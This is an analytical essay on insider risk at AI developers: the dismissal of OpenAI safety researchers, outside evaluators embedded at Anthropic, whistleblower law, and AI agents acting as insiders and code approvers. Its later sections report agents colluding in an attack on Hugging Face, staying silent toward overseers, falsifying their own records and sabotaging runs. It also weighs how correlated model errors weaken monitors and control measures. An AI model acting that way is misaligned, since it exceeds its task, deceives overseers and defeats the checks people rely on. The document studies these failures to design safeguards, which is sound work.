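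Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, but never in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. He says "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean he was accused of leaking, and he denies having done so. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

The disappearing messages are weak evidence unless we know how common they are. OpenAI says Signal wasn't approved, but that its use wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. Suppose that before looking at the phones, investigators thought there was a 10% chance that a given researcher had leaked, and that 90% of leakers use disappearing messages. If 60% of innocent staff in the same position also use them, finding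 them on the researcher's phone raises the chance of a leak only to about 14%. If 5% of innocent staff do, it rises to 67%. The disappearing-message setting also deleted messages that might have cleared the researchers.

The timing supports their suspicion of a pretext, since all three had recently pressed the company on safety. Korbak had been asking for METR to get more access, and Wang had signed a petition to slow AI development. But more than a thousand people at AI companies signed the petition, so signing didn't get most of them fired. The work that made these three prominent critics also put them in regular contact with outsiders, so anyone honestly looking for a leak would probably have investigated them early.

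OpenAI hasn't named the rules it says the three researchers broke, according to Fakti.bg's Bulgarian report *OpenAI уволни трима изследователи заради чувствителна информация*. Naming them could strengthen the company's case. It may have decent legal reasons for saying little, but without details outsiders can't tell a serious leak from a technical breach.

### An inbox she says she didn't want

Wang's case shows how unneeded access can endanger the person who holds it. She says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she asked it to remove that access when the work ended, but she still had it nearly a year later. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September, reported it immediately and showed it to nobody.

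An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. Her statement does not establish how often Wang opened messages, which ones, or why. A log could show how often and which ones, but it would record accidental and deliberate clicks the same way.

Least privilege protects employees too, though organisations usually regard it as protection against them. If OpenAI had removed Wang's access when she says she asked, she could not have opened the message, and the company would have had one less thing to investigate. Automatic expiry, which Anthropic uses for access to its weights, would have ended her access even if the IT department ignored her request. An employee who can't get access removed should at least ask in writing and keep the reply.

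### What fear costs

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral source, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff, but the fear is plausible. Several current OpenAI employees signed a 2024 open letter about safety anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024).

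OpenAI had also fired two safety researchers that spring, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner maintained that he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In an account quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he also said he received an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security.

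OpenAI may have been right each time, but other employees can't see the evidence. They know only that people who spoke up and talked to outsiders lost their jobs. A cautious employee will then avoid even the outside contact that the rules allow, much as a pilot who fears being grounded hides an illness.

Suppose that 20 people know enough about a new design to recognise that it is dangerous, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 88%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 2%, the chance of any report falls to 33%. If a dangerous design appears once in ten years and causes a loss of 1,000 when nobody reports it, the fear adds about 55 to the expected loss each year. To be worthwhile, a leak control that causes this much fear would have to prevent at least that much loss from leaks. Managers could easily miss the added loss, because a leak may end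 up in the news while a report that nobody made leaves no record.

Secrecy has safety benefits too. If a hidden-reasoning technique works well and its details leak, competitors may race to copy it, as Pachocki worried. But outsiders may need some of the same details to judge how well people can monitor the model, so OpenAI can't both keep the technique completely secret and allow a full review.

Clearer rules would reduce the fear without exposing any designs. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the three asking OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations "so that no one has to guess". The company could provide an approved channel that saves messages, and keep a record of the documents it has cleared for sharing. Balesni could then have shown the cleared version of his proposal, and OpenAI could have shown anything he added. Staff would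 still need a private way to complain about the executives who control the channel.

thezvi also argues that OpenAI's agreement with the letter means little, because the company would have expressed agreement whether or not it was sincere. Publishing such rules would be better evidence, particularly if employees then used them to criticise the company and kept their jobs.

### Letting chosen outsiders in

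An AI developer can also reduce the need for informal contact by giving selected outsiders insider access. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The company compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks.

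However, Anthropic chose METR, while a bank can't choose its regulator. The company requires its evaluators to be independent, for instance by owning no Anthropic shares, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. But an evaluator who takes no money from a developer still depends on it for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know this privileged access "comes at a cost".

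METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The architecture exclusion matters most here because the fired researchers were mainly worried about architecture. METR's staff could notice that a new Claude model wrote down less of its reasoning, but Anthropic wouldn't have to show them the design that caused it. A narrower exclusion might work better, where Anthropic tells METR roughly how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down but keeps the method secret.

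Each embedded evaluator is another insider who could leak. At the one-in-10,000 yearly risk assumed earlier for each person, six evaluators add 0.06 percentage points, which is very little compared with the risk from a workforce of thousands. METR's own computers could be a larger danger. METR's *Updates* mention two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, apparently without reaching anything sensitive. Giving evaluators company laptops should reduce that risk.

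Reuters reported that negotiators had also discussed having developers' employees watch the evaluators, and preventing anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second restriction would limit the spread of secrets with tolerable drawbacks. Constant observers would do more harm, because an employee is unlikely to criticise a manager to an evaluator while a colleague listens. METR has asked developers to allow private staff interviews.

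OpenAI has been slower to settle its terms. In September it promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and after the dismissals it said it was finalising contracts. In a pilot, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. METR reported on 22 October that they found several new vulnerabilities. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would cut off METR. The pilot shows that it had not, but testing one system for three weeks is much less than employee-like access.

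### Who decides what evaluators publish

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters article in The Indian Express, cites two people who said that as of 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. One of the sources said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October.

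The terms now vary considerably:

| Work | What the company may remove | What evaluators may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face hack, August | Any non-public information, except the inquiry's general scope and terms | Whether anything important to their conclusions is missing |
| METR inside Anthropic, October | Only narrowly defined categories | They may publicly dispute a removal without revealing the content |
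| SecureBio on Anthropic's biological and chemical risks | Anything, because publication needs approval | No published right to object |

Anthropic puts METR in the highest of three tiers of outside evaluators and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, in the lowest. Evaluators in the middle tier will get less information than METR but have similar publication rights, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Requiring a new evaluator to earn trust is reasonable, but a favourable SecureBio report is weaker evidence than a favourable METR report because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one from SecureBio.

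A right to dispute cuts to a report is useful even if the text is never restored, because readers of an openly disputed report know which conclusion to doubt. METR had done this before, in its March review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks. It read the unredacted version and publicly assessed whether the company's cuts were justified (METR, 2026).

Formal rights don't prevent softer pressure. After testing an OpenAI model in June, METR (2026) described an informal understanding that OpenAI would check METR's report for confidential material but not approve its conclusions. METR didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result of that review. But after the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood edited tone, emphasis and structure in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, but that fear of deterring companies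 from inviting evaluators had influenced their drafting and redactions.

Limits on investigators' access can matter as much as edits to their report. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit for that investigation. The investigators ended up with six days over three visits, and the company provided a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Even with complete freedom to publish, an evaluator would have written a worse report after two days. METR said OpenAI again redacted some of the findings in October's pilot.

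METR has since published two reviews of parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. The more important test will come when METR finds something that would seriously embarrass Anthropic or delay a release.

### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids the companies that build the most capable models from retaliating against some employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

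The protection depends on who makes the report, what they report and who receives it. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes the people who investigated the Hugging Face hack. Bloomberg's source said one of the three was a research programme manager but did not name the person, and a court would have to look at that person's actual duties to decide whether the protection applied.

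The act protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. METR and Redwood are none of these, so the act probably wouldn't protect the researchers' messages to Greenblatt, even if those messages contained only warnings.

Balesni's talks with a senior executive and a board member come closer, but a proposal that the whole industry avoid certain future designs may not describe a "specific and substantial" danger. California's general whistleblower law covers nearly all employees, but it mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and building a model whose reasoning people can't read isn't illegal.

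If the researchers could show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway for a legitimate reason. It would then have to produce the policies and findings it has kept private, so a lawsuit might clarify the facts even if the researchers lost.

In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. Once an employee shows that they suffered harm after making a report, the employer must prove that it acted on other grounds. The directive can also protect someone who reveals a trade secret when necessary to expose the breach. Staff may go to the press only in limited circumstances, for example if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

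The dismissals also fit this directive poorly. The AI Act makes developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't require a model's reasoning to be readable. Its code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code doesn't define "appropriate", so an employee couldn't easily show that a two-day visit broke the rules. EU countries apply the directive through their own employment laws, so an OpenAI employee in Dublin could use it more easily than one in San Francisco.

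| What an employee does | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a manager about a specific catastrophic danger | Protected if the employee works on such risks | Protected if the danger involves a breach of EU law |
| Tells the responsible authority | Protected on the same condition | Protected on the same condition |
| Tells an outside evaluator | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |
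| Tells a journalist | Not protected by the AI act | Protected in limited circumstances |
| Argues against a risky future design | Doubtful | Doubtful |

Searching employees' phones for leaks makes even protected reporting channels less safe, because an investigator reading private messages may also find a complaint to the attorney general. An outside lawyer could do the search instead and tell the company only about messages that contain its secrets.

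The 2024 open letter, reproduced in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. California's law protects reports to regulators and requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel, but it doesn't cover reports to an independent organisation. Legislators could add embedded evaluators to the protected recipients. To limit the risk to trade secrets, they could protect only messages sent through a secure channel to named evaluators who already have access to the company's systems. Under those rules, a company could still fire an employee for leaking to a competitor or a newspaper, but not simply for warning METR.

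## AI agents as insiders and as second approvers

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began inside OpenAI, with AI agents that the company had set to work. An agent is a model that carries out a long task using tools and credentials. Agents now write much of the code at AI developers and help to review it, so they can be both insiders and second approvers who check an insider's work. They are suitable as second approvers only if they are likely to notice what the first insider missed or hid.

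### Why a model can be an insider

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, made this argument about US government agencies in June 2026. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, reason in two steps:

1. An insider has authorised access. Models now run on the US military's classified networks. The military's own AI platform has over 1.3 million users, who can build agents that work with its most sensitive unclassified data.
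2. An insider does something that damages national security, knowingly or not. In tests, models have leaked information, blackmailed people, sabotaged work and tried to copy their own weights elsewhere. Some also lied or secretly used tools that were off limits.

Researchers call a model misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers intended. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that a misaligned model poses a risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of a disloyal employee. Yet most US rules on insiders refer to "a person" or "personnel", so an agency can comply fully without examining its models.

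They are right about the gap in the rules, but a model is less like an employee than they suggest. They concede that a model that misbehaves in a staged test may not do so in real use. Models are also more worrying in one respect, because copies of the same model can share a flaw. In the invented NSA example, 1,000 administrators caused an expected loss of 10 a year, usually through one leaker surrounded by loyal colleagues. If 1,000 copies of one model replaced them, and a flaw had the same one-in-10,000 chance each year of affecting every copy, the expected loss would still be 10. But each copy would cause a loss of 100 at the same time, for a total of 100,000, with no loyal colleague left to notice.

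### Which controls carry over

Least privilege works at least as well on agents as on people. A company can give an agent a credential for one task and cancel it minutes later, which few employees would tolerate. It can also monitor agents more closely, because software can record every command and sometimes the model's written reasoning. The company has to keep these records where the agent can't reach them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face attack, found that about 7% of the agents in its sample had falsified parts of their own records, though only in small trials.

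A human second approver can check an agent's requests too, but agents can make requests faster than a person can review them. If 200 agents each make one risky request an hour, and each takes three minutes to review, an eight-hour day produces 80 hours of reviewing. That is full-time work for ten people, who would probably soon stop reading the requests.

Background checks don't work for AI agents, because a new model has no past conduct to investigate. Testing has to take their place, and Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test each model in the setting where they will use it. Testing is better than vetting in one respect, since a tester can put a model through thousands of staged temptations. But a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and each new version needs testing again.

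Of the safeguards against human insiders, fear of punishment carries over least well to AI agents. An employee may worry about prison or a lost career. During the Hugging Face attack, some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chance of completing their task, because the results would help the others. Agents that had nearly used up their computing budget were especially easy to recruit. METR saw several agents break or end their own runs this way. Threatening to shut down such an agent would hardly deter it. Withdrawing its access still works, and Pistillo and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which behaviour should make a model lose access.

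### An approver that never gets tired

A model can read the five-hundredth change as closely as the first, unlike a nurse at the end of a shift. It is also nearly always available, which greatly reduces the losses from delay. In the first section's example, where each delayed response caused a loss of 500, waiting for a human partner caused a loss of about 20 a year, more than the 8 the rule prevented. If the operator is available 98% of the time and the program 99.9%, the added chance of delay is only 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.001 per emergency, and the yearly loss from delay falls to about 1.

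The rule is then well worth having. Even a poor AI approver would be worth using, as long as q, the chance that it lets a harmful act through, stays below about 0.9.

In 2025, Anthropic reported a cautious version of this, using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially those in less sensitive files and minor updates to changes that had already passed review. It also required additional reviews for some changes to the code around its model weights and security systems. This division of work seems sensible because a small edit made after approval is an obvious place to hide something, and a busy colleague is unlikely to reread the whole change.

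### What happened to human review when output doubled

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured by the number of pull requests, within a year. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what followed, using the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

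| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then its total number of pull requests had roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each had about twice as much to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled.

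The number of pull requests with no human review rose more than the percentages alone show, because the total also grew. If the unreviewed share went from 11% to 32% while the total tripled, the number of unreviewed pull requests rose about ninefold.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Engineers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before. This result is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, although the measure misses many defects. It is much less reassuring about sabotage, because a competent saboteur would write a change that works, and nobody would have a reason to undo it.

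Other firms may see a smaller effect, because this company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, and its developers chose when to start using the tools. Reviewers had less time for all code changes, but they don't seem to have been especially lax about AI-written ones. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those with an AI label were as likely as the others to get a human review.

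Open-source software shows a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of agent-written pull requests sampled from popular projects had no recorded review, and only about 16% had one by a person. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in AI research code from 224 organisations, people reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes, with a typical gap of 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor produced, so a few very productive people may account for most of it.

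### Seven hundred agents and no alarm

If AI tools are replacing human reviewers, it matters whether agents stop each other. The Hugging Face attack is the largest test of this so far, though an unplanned one. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant each to work alone. Some had impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

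The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assignment. But of 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "peers doing it. We should continue." Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

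If each of the 1,200 agents had had an independent 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance of all of them staying silent would have been 0.99^1,200, or about six in a million. So either each agent was far less likely to report than that, or their decisions were not independent, and probably both. About 95% of the participants were copies of a single unreleased model, and they were reading each other's messages. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and they didn't raise the alarm either.

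An AI approver wouldn't necessarily let through 90% of harmful requests. Most of the agents that OpenAI started never joined the group, those that did were often already looking for a way to cheat, and nobody had assigned any of them to check the others. Axios also describes an agent that dropped its plan to contact a real person using stolen access after another agent vetoed it. Agents can evidently refuse each other, but that veto stopped only one step of an attack that both continued to support.

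### What shared errors do to q

The first section took q as 0.2 for a single approver. If several approvers must all agree and their failures are independent, the chance that a harmful act gets past n of them is qⁿ, which shrinks very quickly. Copies of one model are not independent. Let c be the share of cases in which all the approvers succeed or fail together, and assume that they are independent in the rest. Then:

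**Chance that all n approvers fail = cq + (1 − c)qⁿ**

With q at 0.2, this gives:

| Approvers | Independent (c = 0) | Half shared (c = 0.5) | Mostly shared (c = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.4% | 18.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10% | 18% |

However many approvers a company adds, the chance never falls below cq, and the nine extra copies in the last column barely reduce it. One inattentive human could reduce it more. The second nurses in the hospital simulation let through about two-thirds of the errors that reached them. A person who did as badly, but whose failures were unrelated to the model's, would reduce the 20% to about 13%.

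The table assumes that the request didn't come from the approver's own model. If a copy of the same model wrote the harmful change, even the first approver's q may be much higher than 0.2. At q = 0.9, an approver saves only 1 a year, which is about equal to the loss from delay.

Nobody has measured c for approving dangerous actions, but tests with multiple-choice questions give some idea. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both models got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of tests and 60% in another, at least about twice the rate the researchers' baselines predicted. For one closely related pair, the figure was 97%. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, so the problem may grow as models improve.

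Using a second model from another company gives limited protection against shared errors. In the same study, two models from one developer were only about 2 to 7 percentage points more likely to share an error than two from different developers, after allowing for other similarities. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found that an OpenAI model and Claude models gave the same wrong answers with high confidence, though on very few questions.

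How a company combines the opinions of several models also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that the majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, however, at least one model was right. For approvals, this suggests that one objection should be enough to send a change to a person, even if most of the models approve it. This rule would produce more false alarms. If each of 15 models independently objects to 2% of harmless changes, people will have to review about 26% of them. Using two or three dissimilar models would be more practical.

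Models may also favour their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that AI monitors judged the same action differently when the conversation implied they had taken it themselves, and the effect was largest for incorrect code and harmful actions. A company can reduce this bias by having a fresh copy of the model review the change without being told who wrote it.

It is less clear whether a model can recognise its own code without being told. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found only one clear case of a model preferring its own code, and that preference disappeared once surface features such as length were controlled for, so deliberate cooperation based on recognition is still speculative. Shared errors don't require recognition. Two different models can also fail together if both rely on the same false description of a change, as Bybit's signers relied on one web page. The approver should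 therefore read the code itself rather than the author's summary.

### Taking the tools away in an emergency

A company that finds its agents misbehaving will want to switch them off, but the people handling the emergency may need the same model to help read the records of what the agents did. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had about 1,300 such records, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 70 working years to read them all.

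The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and tended to describe the agents' conduct too charitably, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They still thought they could not have finished in time without it. The model's safety filters, which block help with hacking, hindered their work until OpenAI removed them. This small lockout ended quickly because OpenAI was cooperating. A hospital or bank under attack might not get an exemption so fast, so AI developers should approve emergency responders for exemptions in advance.

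Engineers who repair systems face a similar problem. When OpenAI withdrew an internal model that had posted its test results online, an employee quoted by Transformer praised the company for doing so even though it slowed the company down. Slower research is tolerable, but the loss from delay, D, would be much larger if the tool disappeared during an outage and the engineers had to repair code that no person had read. The software company's ninefold increase in unreviewed changes suggests that this could happen quickly.

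Developers can avoid some of this by separating an agent's power to change systems from its power to read and explain them. In an emergency they could revoke every agent's power to make changes at once and still let responders use the agents to read and explain the systems, though responders would have to treat the answers with suspicion. An older model or one from another supplier would be a useful backup if it doesn't run on the systems under attack. Staff also need to practise repairs with every AI tool switched off. Facebook's engineers had never rehearsed losing the network their own tools relied on.
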